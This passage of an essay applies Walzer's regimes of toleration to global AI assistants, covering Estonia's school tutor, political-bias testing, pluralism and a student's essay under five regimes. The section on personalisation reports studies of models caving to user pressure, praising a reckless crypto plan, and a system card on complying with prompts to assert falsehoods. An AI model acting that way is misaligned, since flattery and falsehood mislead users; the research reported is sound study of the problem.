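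Official concern in Estonia is mostly that AI apps will reflect too little of the national culture. A risk analysis that the foundation commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics identified 12 risks. In AI Leap's summary, one is that the app may not be grounded enough in the Estonian curriculum and culture, which could threaten the survival of the language. Another, "value drift," is that an app controlled by a foreign provider may convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's. But the centre also warns that a domestic app might be lower in quality and less secure. The foundation is now working with the Estonian Language Institute to evaluate how well models fit the country's language and culture, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

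There is more evidence on use than on learning. About 900 students tried the app before its national release, and Apolitical reports that they liked getting questions instead of answers. By March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 students had activated accounts, and slightly under half of those, or fewer than one in five of all students, used the app each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students," a figure that probably counts everyone with access.

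The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app's effects on learning, with results due in late 2026. The trial measures test results, motivation and study habits, so it will not settle the cultural question. With use this low, the app probably does not yet have much influence on students' sense of nationality.

In autumn 2026, however, the programme expanded to vocational and basic schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Basic-school pupils do not get the app yet.

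### Russian speakers and smaller languages

Apolitical also reports that the app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. This detail may be wrong, because Apolitical used AI to help write its case study. If it is correct, the rule matters most to Russian speakers, who make up more than a quarter of Estonia's population.

All Estonian schools are moving to teaching only in Estonian by the 2029–2030 school year, according to ERR News' *AI chatbot planned to take on Estonian as a second language*. Equality is a serious argument for this change. The Estonian Human Development Report (2026) finds that Russian-medium schools in Tallinn have lower results and pupils from poorer families on average, and attributes this to segregation by language. United Nations human rights experts criticised the reform in 2023 as a threat to minority education, but that same year the European Court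 of Human Rights found that a comparable reform in Latvia did not discriminate against Russian-speaking pupils.

An AI tutor weakens one common argument for a single language of instruction, that teaching in two costs too much. A small country such as Estonia may not find enough chemistry teachers for two languages, but an AI tutor can already explain chemistry in Russian. A rule against tutoring in Russian therefore needs another justification, such as giving students more practice in Estonian.

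Another reason is specific to AI. Waight and colleagues found that models describe governments with controlled media more favourably in those countries' languages. If that holds for Russian, a tutor that discussed Estonian history in Russian might repeat the Kremlin's version of it. That risk would justify caution about politics, but not refusing to explain a chemical reaction in Russian to a struggling student.

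The Estonian Language Institute and a state education agency are also planning a chatbot called Keelekratt that pupils can use to practise spoken Estonian. It should help Russian speakers join the majority but is not meant to help them keep Russian.

Leaving minority culture to private life works better for groups that have publishers, schools or a large country to support them. A Russian-speaking student in Estonia who finds the school tutor too narrow can use almost any commercial assistant in Russian at home. Speakers of smaller languages have fewer alternatives. Võro, a language of south-eastern Estonia, has tens of thousands of speakers, but few assistants write it well, and standard Estonian developed mainly from northern speech.

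### The minority treaties and developers' promises

Minorities in nation-states have relied on outside guarantees before. After the First World War, the victorious powers made Poland and several other states in eastern Europe sign treaties to protect their minorities, guaranteed by the League of Nations. The Polish treaty gave rights to individual Polish nationals who belonged to minorities, not to the minorities as groups. Walzer calls the guarantee "chimerical," because most of the new states ignored or annulled the treaties and the League could not enforce them. Minorities could petition the League, but only a member of its Council could turn a petition into a case. Poland stopped cooperating with the system in 1934.

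A better procedure achieved more in Upper Silesia, a region divided between Germany and Poland, where a 1922 convention let individuals complain directly to the Council. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish man who had lost his job at a department store, used this right to challenge Germany's anti-Jewish laws. Germany suspended the laws in its part of the region until the convention expired in 1937.

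Estonia went further than most treaties required. A 1925 law let minorities with at least 3,000 members elect councils to run their own schools and cultural institutions, and the German and Jewish communities did so. The arrangement lasted until the Soviet annexation, though Walzer is right that nation-states rarely give groups such powers.

A developer's promises differ from the League of Nations' minority treaties because the developer can enforce them without an army. If a ministry used an assistant to persecute a minority, OpenAI could withdraw the model, but the League had no such control over Poland's schools. However, the developer is less independent than the League was, because it writes the promise, decides whether anyone has broken it and earns money from the customer it would have to punish. Its promise to keep the balance of facts also does not bind government services, so a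 minority student may have only the red lines to rely on.

Bernheim's case suggests a practical improvement. A developer could let anyone affected by a local version complain to an outside body, and could publish that body's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board does something similar for social media posts. Walzer thinks the effort behind the minority treaties is "well worth repeating," and the right of individual complaint is probably the part most worth copying.

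### One standard for each country, or one for the world

The nation-state model supports a uniform value policy for assistants in each country's public institutions. An elected majority would decide how assistants in public schools and offices present the country's history and customs, so the policy would vary between countries. Minorities would remain free to use other assistants or build their own. Without that freedom, they would lose the private life that a liberal nation-state leaves them.

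The headscarf dispute suggests how to handle exceptions. Suppose religious parents could choose a version of the school tutor that skips sex education. By Walzer's reasoning, the school would have to reconsider if students said the setting was forced on them. It would be safer to let students ask the tutor about sex privately from the start. Estonia's rule on private correspondence gives students some privacy from teachers, though a student may have more need of privacy from her parents.

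The same regime gives little support for using one culture's default worldwide. Such a policy would be uniform and easy to maintain, but its users would be like a minority without being citizens. A country like Estonia can at least negotiate with the developer, but Võro speakers cannot easily do so for themselves. The policy also lacks the majority that a nation-state's public culture is supposed to represent. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in May 2026, according to OpenAI, and probably no single nation accounted for most of them.

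## Immigrant societies, where individuals choose under common rules

No nation has a permanent majority in an immigrant society. Walzer's main example is the United States, where immigrants dispersed and no group had a territory to govern. The first immigrants usually believed they were founding a nation-state of their own, and the state became more neutral only as later arrivals weakened the first group's control of it.

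No group may coerce its members, take over public space or monopolise public money. Walzer thinks churches and ethnic societies, as voluntary associations, are threatened more by the indifference of their own members than by the intolerance of other groups.

An immigrant society tolerates people as individuals, "under their proper names", whereas a nation-state tolerates them "under their generic names", for instance as Muslims. In an immigrant society, one Muslim woman may cover her hair while her sister does not, and each has to accept the other's version of Islam because the society around them accepts both.

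The regime works less well for people who did not come as immigrants, such as conquered indigenous peoples and the descendants of slaves. Walzer thinks a group that is poor, stigmatized and politically weak all at once can't sustain strong institutions of its own, and its members can't easily rise one by one as immigrants did.

### Hyphens and degrees of neutrality

Walzer thinks the political and cultural halves of a hyphenated identity, such as Italian-American, change each other. The culture becomes "American-Italian", quite distinct from anything in Italy, while the politics takes on an ethnic style. He thinks John Kennedy, for example, remained an Irish "pol" and Mario Cuomo an Italian Christian Democrat. He doubts that such differences will last in that form, but he does not expect everyone to end up the same.

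In the 1950s, advertisements on American buses and trains urged people to "attend the church of your choice." The slogan favoured no denomination, but it favoured religion over unbelief and suited groups whose worship resembled that of the first Protestant immigrants. Walzer concludes that neutrality is always a matter of degree. The slogan's bias remained tolerable because nobody had to attend a church to be a citizen.

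The United States has also tolerated both less and more than the model implies. It did not tolerate Mormon polygamy, although the practice affected only Mormon households. But it let Amish parents take their children out of school earlier than the law normally allows. In principle this respected individual choices to live as Amish, but Walzer admits that in practice it tolerated the community's control over its children, which is easier to accept when a group is small and seeks no influence over outsiders.

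### Civil religion and the intolerant

Walzer borrows the term *civil religion* from Rousseau. It covers the political doctrines, historical stories, heroes, holidays and memorials through which a state impresses itself on its members, especially children and newcomers. In an immigrant society it gives people of very different backgrounds a shared identity, so their other differences seem less threatening. An Irish-American family and a Jewish-American family can both celebrate Thanksgiving while keeping their own holidays.

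A civil religion works best when it contains little religious doctrine. Walzer thinks that if Robespierre had managed to tie the French republic to a complete deist theology, he might have permanently estranged Catholics, Muslims and Jews from it. Communist governments made a similar mistake with militant atheism. Most states sensibly keep the creed vague, because beliefs contradict one another more readily than stories do.

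Walzer points out that most of the groups the domestic regimes already tolerate are themselves intolerant, so he disagrees with the many writers who regard whether to tolerate the intolerant as the hardest question in the theory of toleration. He would tolerate such groups but deny them state power. A sect may expel its heretics and tell its neighbours that they will be damned, but it may not persecute the heretics or harass the neighbours. Separating church and state keeps all religious authorities from political power, on the realistic assumption that any of them might abuse it. Ethnic militants may be just as fanatical, so ethnicity must also be separated from the state.

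Walzer thinks democracy also requires separating party politics from the state. A party that wins an election may turn its ideology into laws, but it may not make party history a compulsory school subject, declare the day it took power a national holiday or ban other parties' publications. Movements that want total control may preach, write and meet, but the state can bar them from competing for power.

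### One assistant with many settings

Walzer does not apply his account to software. An assistant modelled on an immigrant society would have one set of rules for everyone. Within those rules, each user, rather than a government, church or employer, would decide how the assistant handles moral, religious and political matters.

ChatGPT's consumer version comes fairly close to this regime. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* gives the examples of a teacher who wants clear explanations with sources and a caregiver who wants empathy. It adds that the controls for setting these preferences change how ChatGPT communicates facts, not the facts themselves.

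The separations carry over quite well to AI assistants. A preacher could get help with a sermon on the damnation of unbelievers, but not with a plan to harass unbelievers on his street. A governing party could pass laws that bind the developer, but it could not write its ideology into everyone's defaults. President Trump's order against "woke" AI is a difficult case because he demanded neutrality while singling out one side's ideology as the danger.

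### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways in which a model can serve people who disagree:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
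- **Steerable pluralism.** The model can answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of a population think it is fine to eat meat, 30% think it depends on how farmers treat the animals, and 10% think it is wrong. An Overton-pluralistic assistant would explain all three views to everyone. A steerable one would answer from within Jain ethics if a Jain asked it to. A distributional one would tell about 10% of users that eating meat is wrong, whoever they were.

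Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but a poor fit for an immigrant society, because the answer a user gets does not depend on anything she chose. Steerable pluralism fits best, provided the user does the steering. Overton pluralism is a sensible default for people who have not stated a perspective.

Even so, users can't settle everything for themselves, because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives, such as hateful ones, to exclude. Sorensen and colleagues warn that setting the range of reasonable answers badly creates false balance, and that steering a model towards a broad group can produce stereotypes. These treat people under their generic names, as members of a group rather than as individuals. For example, an assistant that learns a user is Catholic might assume she opposes contraception, though a great many Catholics don't.

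Models are still only moderately good at learning one person's values. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang et al., 2025) gave leading models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked them to predict others. The models were right only 55% to 65% of the time. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) had more success with short descriptions of a person's values, which a model wrote from examples of that person's ratings. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples and were more informative than demographics.

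A written profile also suits this regime because its owner can read and correct it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between guidance a user has authorised and goals someone else sets for her. A student might tell an assistant to refuse to write her essays for the rest of term. If it later refuses, it is restricting her, but on her own instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues also want communities to be able to customise assistants, which an immigrant society could accept only for members who opt in.

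### How developers measure even-handedness

An assistant with common rules has to be reasonably neutral, and developers have begun to measure whether theirs are. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, on whether the assistant:

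- dismisses the user's viewpoint
- amplifies the user's slant
- presents political opinions as its own
- covers only one side of a legitimate dispute
- refuses to discuss politics without a valid reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All were close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias. That rate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

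Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A model is even-handed if it answers both with the same care and detail. Anthropic also measures how often models acknowledge opposing views and how often they refuse. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic still assesses political even-handedness in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

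OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own models for political bias. OpenAI's grader was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models being tested. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead lists behaviours it wants to stop. Axios, in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), quotes Anthropic's admission that it also faces this difficulty because "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias."

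Outside tests have their own problems. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the result depended heavily on the Post's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words and to language for ninth-graders. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

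| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One fringe question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, which few Republicans support. The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of each party's supporters take their side's position.

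The replication is persuasive about the 80% figure, but it doesn't show that the models are neutral. An assistant could always present both sides and still favour the same one. When two newer models rescored the answers in the last row for overall leaning, they placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of centre, compared with 15.8% of Claude's. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. The researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

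These tests also mostly measure an assistant's behaviour under ordinary instructions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that users could easily get round most chatbots' guardrails against taking political sides, with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 as the exceptions. An operator's instructions may matter more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts asking it to assert falsehoods.

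### Neutral for whom

What counts as left or right also depends on the country. The LessWrong replication attributes part of the models' lean to their international outlook, since conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept public healthcare while Americans associate it with the left. If this is right, the same answer cannot look neutral in both Houston and Toronto. A developer could adjust the answer to each country's politics, but then its policy would vary by place, which this regime is supposed to avoid.

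OpenAI started its bias testing with American English and reports early signs that the same forms of bias appear in other regions. This testing is useful for finding one-sided answers, but it doesn't locate the political centre in Jordan or Brazil or help much where politics has more than two sides. A dozen Danish parties won seats in the 2022 general election, and researchers used a candidate test from that election to examine several widely used models. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the lead author, Stephanie Brandl, says all of the most popular chatbots "tend to favor certain parties" when people ask whom to vote for.

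The best response is probably for an assistant to follow neutral procedures without claiming that the results are neutral. It can give every request the same care, decline to choose a party for the user, and disclose which disputes its developer has tested. Some of its answers will still suit some users better than others, as the bus advertisements did. How much this matters depends on whether the other users can easily get a different answer and whether they lose anything important by asking.

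### Published rules as a civil religion

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution resemble a civil religion in one respect, because each is a common creed meant to let people with different creeds use the same service. Walzer's advice to keep such a creed thin would favour OpenAI's preference for few hard rules. Anthropic's emphasis on virtue is riskier, since a devout user may have a different idea of good character.

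The likeness is otherwise weak. A civil religion teaches citizens a shared identity, but few users have read either document, and strangers who use the same assistant hardly feel like compatriots. The documents are mostly for training the model. In its system card, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude towards the values the constitution describes. For users, the rules are more like a published school curriculum, which parents can inspect and criticise without attending the lessons.

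Publishing an assistant's rules is still valuable. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, says users need clarity about the value systems behind companies' assistants (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). But published rules can't create the loyalty that leads citizens to put up with one another, so a developer should not count on its users having that loyalty.

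### Whether individual choice dissolves groups

Walzer leaves open whether groups can survive when their members are free to choose. Religious communities had done fairly well in the United States, perhaps partly because intolerance had held many of them together, while ethnic groups had done less well. People who are free to choose might also choose alike because they all take suggestions from the same AI assistant, a possibility Walzer did not consider.

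In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some with AI suggestions that appeared as they typed and some without. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort, because the Indians, though free to reject every suggestion, more often had to correct one such as pizza or Christmas.

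Other experiments that did not compare cultures have also found a loss of variety. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that people who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more alike. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, also in 2024, compared essays people wrote with help from one of two models. A model trained on human feedback reduced the variety of the essays, while an older model without that training did not. Most of the loss came from the text the model contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before. This fits evidence in Sorensen and colleagues that standard alignment training may reduce the range of a model's answers. The difference between the two models also suggests that developers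 could reduce the loss of variety.

At least one large experiment points the other way. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people in over 40 countries to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier participants' ideas, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. When many of the ideas shown came from AI, the group's ideas became more diverse, though individual ideas were no more creative. The results may differ because people can react against unfamiliar ideas when they see several of them, but adopt the model's wording when they accept its suggested ending to a sentence.

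None of these experiments shows that groups are dissolving. They were short and measured only texts, and an essay about Diwali keeps its subject even when it is written in an American style. The change is a bit like the one in Walzer's American-Italian culture, which changed a great deal without disappearing. The larger risk to groups may be that members stop needing one another. A young man who asks an assistant about a fast has one less reason to ask his imam, and voluntary associations depend on such contact. But the same assistant could help him read the Arabic his grandparents spoke. No study mentioned here measures which effect is larger.

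### Personalisation and flattery

An assistant that adapts to each user could avoid some of this sameness, but it may tell people what they already think. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this can make a system look pluralistic when it isn't. If an assistant agrees with a socialist in one conversation and a libertarian in the next, its answers together cover both views, but neither user has encountered any disagreement.

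To illustrate this, they wrote 198 short exchanges on subjects such as health, money and work. In each, a user makes a debatable claim and then insists on it without giving a new reason. For example, a user wants to put their entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model advises against it, the user complains that this advice is too cautious, and the model then says the plan makes sense.

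Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of the exchanges, and coders judged that it had a good reason for only 18.4% of these changes. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the exchanges, moved 81.4% of the time and had a good reason for 11.2% of its changes. The models held firm more often on factual questions than on personal ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the exchanges, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. Coders also had to count ambiguous cases as giving in. Both models are old, and Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the study as illustrative. But the basic weakness is well known, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

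Personalisation seems to make sycophancy worse. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of conversations from 38 users. User summaries like those a memory feature keeps produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Context made the models echo a user's views more only when they could infer those views accurately, so better personalisation could increase flattery.

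Whether an assistant agrees with everyone matters particularly in an immigrant society. Walzer thinks ordinary believers there often become tolerant because they can't avoid daily encounters with people unlike themselves, including members of their own group who live differently. An assistant that agrees with everyone offers no such encounters, so it would leave each user free to choose but less aware that others had chosen otherwise.

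A developer could let users set the assistant's perspective and still have it mention, where it matters, that reasonable people disagree. A devout user might find this irritating or even disrespectful. Walzer answers parents with similar objections that respecting diversity can't mean forbidding a society to teach respect for diversity. That argument seems to justify a brief note when a contested subject first comes up, but it would not justify arguing with her every time she asks about her own faith.

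### The same rules for everyone and settings for each person

Taken strictly, this regime would give all users the same rules and let the value policy vary only with their own choices. An assistant would not become more favourable to a government because a user lives under it, or more conservative because her name sounds Muslim. A ministry could not order a slanted version for its citizens. If the law required one, the developer would have to stay out of the country, and people there would lose the service.

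Communities could still have their own assistants, on the terms that apply to churches. A Catholic assistant would be fine as long as adults chose it freely and could leave it without penalty, but it would be a problem if an employer required it. Children are a harder case because someone else chooses for them at first, and the Amish exception shows that even the United States sometimes lets a community make that choice. One reasonable compromise would let parents choose the settings for a young child and hand over more of them as the child grows up.

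Equal rules would not give everyone equally good choices. Walzer notes that when a state offers all groups support on the same terms, groups with more resources can make better use of it, and that equalising the groups would take considerable public money. A Võro speaker may have the same settings menu as an English speaker, but no setting will help her much if the model writes Võro badly. To give her a comparable choice, someone would have to spend far more per speaker on Võro than on English.

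## Which regime a global assistant resembles, and where the comparison fails

Which regime an assistant resembles matters when a user, her government, her religious community and the developer disagree about what the assistant should give her. Most requests, such as help with a spreadsheet, cause no such disagreement.

Suppose a university student in a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality asks an assistant to help her write an essay in favour of same-sex marriage for a student magazine. Penalties under such bans vary widely. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 set a maximum of 20 years in prison for promotion. Russia extended its ban to audiences of all ages in 2022 and punishes breaches mainly with fines, though it has since outlawed the "international LGBT movement" as extremist.

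The example stretches Walzer's theory a little. Reiner (2011) explains in *Political Thought and Political Action* that Walzer wrote mainly about cultural and religious groups. He set dissident individuals aside because they are easier to tolerate and failing to tolerate them does less damage than failing to tolerate a whole group. The student is a dissident individual, but her request raises the question of who decides about marriage, which every regime has to answer.

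### One essay under five regimes

In an empire, the answer depends on who provides the assistant. If the student uses one from a religious university, the university has probably told it not to argue for same-sex marriage, so it declines. The developer's common code contains nothing about marriage, and the developer's staff treat the refusal as the university's business. The student learns the reason only if the university chooses to explain or the code requires an explanation. She can complain to the university, or try the global version if she has access to it.

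In international society, the assistant follows the country's law, so it declines and tells her that the law is the reason. She would have to persuade legislators or a court to change the law, but the ban covers many of the arguments she would need. A friend studying abroad could get the whole essay from the same company.

Consociations often leave marriage to each community. Lebanon has no civil marriage, so couples marry under a religious community's law or go abroad. An assistant shared by such communities might describe each one's teaching and decline to argue for any side. The student could read this rule and find out which delegates agreed to it. To change it, she would need a delegate willing to reopen the bargain. She might not find one, because gay people are a minority in every community and have no delegates of their own.

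A liberal nation-state would separate public assistants from private ones. The university's assistant could explain marriage as the country's law defines it, and the student could use another assistant at home to argue that the law is wrong. Under the ban in this example, she would get the same refusal at home, so the ban belongs to a nation-state that has stopped being liberal.

In an immigrant society, the assistant writes a student's essay because she asked for it, and it helps a classmate argue the opposite with equal care. It should also tell her that publishing may be a crime and how severe the penalty is, so that she can weigh the risk. If the government then blocks the service, she can appeal only to that same government.

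The table applies the five questions to her request, taking the nation-state in its liberal form.

| | Empire | International society | Consociation | Nation-state | Immigrant society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tolerates? | The developer | The developer and other states | The communities, through their delegates | The majority | Everyone |
| What do they tolerate? | The university's rule | The country's ban | Each community's law on marriage | The student, as a dissenting citizen | Her choice of what to argue |
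| Who sets the limit? | The developer, in a short code | The state, within the developer's red lines | The delegates together | The majority, within civil liberties | The developer, with the same rules for all |
| Who enforces it? | Mostly the university | The developer, under threat of a block | A joint body | Ministries and courts | The developer |
| Who can leave? | Anyone who can reach the global version | Anyone who can emigrate or get round the block | Anyone another community will accept | Anyone with a private assistant | Anyone, unless the state blocks the service |
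| Does she get the essay? | No | No, and she learns why | No, but she gets every community's view | Yes, at least from a private assistant | Yes, with a warning |

### When the student is in danger

In a variant of this case, somebody has posted the student's draft and home address online, and several men are waiting outside her building. She asks the assistant what to do and where she can go.

All five regimes can support giving a frightened woman basic safety advice, but for different reasons. Imperial officials wanted order in the streets. In international society, a state that bans promotion does not normally forbid telling someone to lock the door. No community in a consociation could plausibly claim a vital interest in denying her help. A nation-state owes her protection as a citizen. In an immigrant society, she can't make her own choices if she isn't safe.

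The agreement is weakest under empire and international society. If the men are her relatives, a traditional empire might leave the matter to the community's elders, and she would then depend on a rule that keeps emergency information available to everyone. In international society, a threat to one student is far less severe than the atrocities that justify intervention. She would have to rely on the developer's own promises, and OpenAI's promise of access to safety information covers only its consumer products.

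The answers diverge again over the details. An assistant would usually tell someone in her position to call the police, but where the police enforce the ban, that call could get her arrested. The safest place might be a shelter run by a gay rights group, and the government might regard sharing the shelter's address as promotion. In 2022, Uganda's authorities shut down Sexual Minorities Uganda, one of the country's best-known gay rights groups. A government assistant could therefore satisfy a general duty to give safety information and still send her only to officials she has good reason to fear. The duty would protect her much better if it explicitly covered independent organisations and required the assistant to warn users when contacting the police might be dangerous.

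### Consumer, government and open models

For most requests, a consumer assistant such as ChatGPT most resembles the immigrant society. For the student's essay it moves towards international society, because OpenAI's rules on localization make an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI has also long left Russia off its list of supported countries, so a Russian student would first have to get around that restriction to use ChatGPT.

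Some of the variation in consumer assistants fits none of Walzer's five regimes. The differences in an assistant's answers between languages probably come mostly from training text, so nobody chose them out of respect for anyone's customs. An arrangement for coexistence needs somebody who can explain and change it, but a developer may not even know these differences exist.

To its developer, a government version of an assistant resembles a province in an empire, but to a student or citizen it resembles the public culture of a nation-state. The student would encounter the ministry's rule about marriage and have no direct way to appeal to the developer. The adapted ChatGPT reported for the UAE would probably resemble both regimes in this way if ministries offered it to the public.

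The consociation column is nearly empty, because no widely used assistant gives communities a veto over its common rules.

Openly released models are different because the developer publishes their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, and anyone with suitable equipment can download, run and alter them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 this way in January 2025. The following month, the American company Perplexity published a version it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. DeepSeek could not have stopped this, or stopped someone else from training the model to avoid more of these questions.

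There is no general answer to who sets and enforces the limit for an open model. A licence may forbid some uses, but its author can rarely find out what happens on a stranger's computer. An open model is therefore better described as material for building a regime than as a regime itself. A religious university could build a strict assistant on it, and the student could run another copy on her laptop. Her copy would write the essay without leaving a record on a company's servers, and no government could switch it off remotely.

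She would also lose some protection. Her copy might suggest a shelter that closed last year, and no developer would be responsible for correcting it. The freedom is unequal, because most people can't set up a model and will use one that somebody else runs. For them, the operator's rules matter much more than the right to download the weights.

### Walzer's mixed cases

Present services mix regimes, as many countries do. Walzer devotes the third chapter of *On Toleration* to four cases that fit no single regime: France, Israel, Canada and the European Community.

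France is the classic nation-state, but Walzer also counts it among the world's "leading immigrant societies." Giordano (2013) writes in *Regimes of Toleration in Nation-States and in Consociations* that France's constitutions of 1791 and 1793 let resident foreigners become citizens without first proving that they had acquired a French identity. During the nineteenth century, France increasingly expected them to learn the language and way of life first. It could absorb many immigrants and remain a nation-state as long as they assimilated. Reiner explains that North African Muslims and Jews seeking group recognition challenge this model, and that Walzer thought their demands might lead to something like the Ottoman millets.

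Walzer does not expect France to become another United States. In an interview published in The Jewish Chronicle, he said that the English settlers in America let themselves become a minority in their own country, but the French will not, because every nation-state wants to keep its majority.

Israel combines three of the domestic regimes. It is a nation-state with a Jewish majority and an Arab minority. Its religious courts, which control marriage and divorce, descend from the millets. Its Jewish citizens came from dozens of countries with different customs, so among themselves they resemble an immigrant society. This combination can produce odd results. Two men cannot marry in Israel because no religious authority there will marry them, but since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling the state has registered same-sex marriages performed abroad.

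Canada is an immigrant society with two large exceptions. The French settlers of Quebec came as colonists, and the British later conquered them. The Aboriginal peoples were there long before either, and settlers conquered them too. Both groups have claims to self-government that the descendants of Italian or Ukrainian immigrants do not.

Canada manages such tensions partly through a constitutional clause that lets the federal parliament or a province pass a law despite certain protected rights. The exemption expires after five years unless legislators renew it. Quebec has used the clause to protect its language laws. In *Tolerantie Canadese stijl*, Williams, an American political theorist who had moved to Canada, writes that she first thought the clause violated basic constitutional principles. She came to value it as a form of "muddling through" that obliges politicians to keep defending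 their exceptions in public. A developer could likewise make local exceptions to its rules expire unless they are renewed, since exceptions otherwise tend to stay in place because nobody has a reason to reopen them.

Walzer treated the European Community, now part of the European Union, as something new, neither an empire nor a consociation. Its members remain nation-states but accept some common rules, which individuals can use against them. In 2018, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Romania could not refuse residence to a Romanian citizen's American husband on the ground that it did not recognise marriages between men. The couple had married in Brussels. The court did not require Romania to introduce same-sex marriage.

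A global assistant is also a mixture, and of the four mixed cases it probably most resembles the European Union. In both, a centre without an army applies some common rules, while states keep control of most sensitive subjects. But member states help write the Union's rules and can leave by a known procedure, whereas most governments have no such say over a developer's code.

The mix of regimes also depends on how a person reaches the assistant. In Israel, religious courts govern a citizen's marriage, while ordinary law governs her vote. A student may use a ministry's assistant in the library and a consumer one on the bus, so the rules she is under can change several times a day even though the model may be the same.

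The balance can shift over time too. Sepczyńska treats the five types as a basis for many mixtures. She classifies Poland as an empire under the Jagiellonian kings, a consociation when it formed a commonwealth with Lithuania, and a nation-state after 1918. An assistant that began as one choice among many could become more like a state institution if schools and offices stopped accepting the alternatives.

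Walzer calls designing a mixture from the best parts of each regime "bad utopianism," because the features people admire in an arrangement are often "functionally related to the things we fear." An imperial centre can be neutral partly because it answers to none of the communities, which is also why they can't remove it. A developer would run into the same problem if it promised a religious school full control over its assistant and promised every pupil free access to the global version. Each promise is attractive, but the second reduces the control the school was promised.

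This does not rule out deliberate mixtures. Canada's five-year limit seems to work as a compromise because nobody pretends that it gives both sides everything. Transferring a complete arrangement is harder. Giordano compares European nation-states with the plural societies of Southeast Asia and concludes that neither region can simply adopt the other's way of recognising ethnic and cultural differences. A developer would be attempting this kind of transfer if it applied one country's balance between state, community and individual everywhere.

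### Objections to the comparison

One might doubt that a developer can resemble any political regime, since it has no citizens or territory. Regimes of toleration keep the peace among people who might otherwise kill one another. Kozlarek (1999) notes in *Michael Walzer* that Walzer's justification of toleration begins with survival, because persecution often leads to death. An assistant's refusal to write an essay is much less serious, and no developer has to police the streets.

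Walzer counts international society as a regime even though it has no citizens or territory of its own, so a developer's lack of them does not rule out the comparison. A developer resembles a ruler to the extent that people depend on something it controls and must accept rules they did not write. The comparison is therefore strong for a pupil who is permitted only one AI tutor, but weak for an adult with five assistants on her phone, for whom a developer is closer to a publisher with firm editorial rules.

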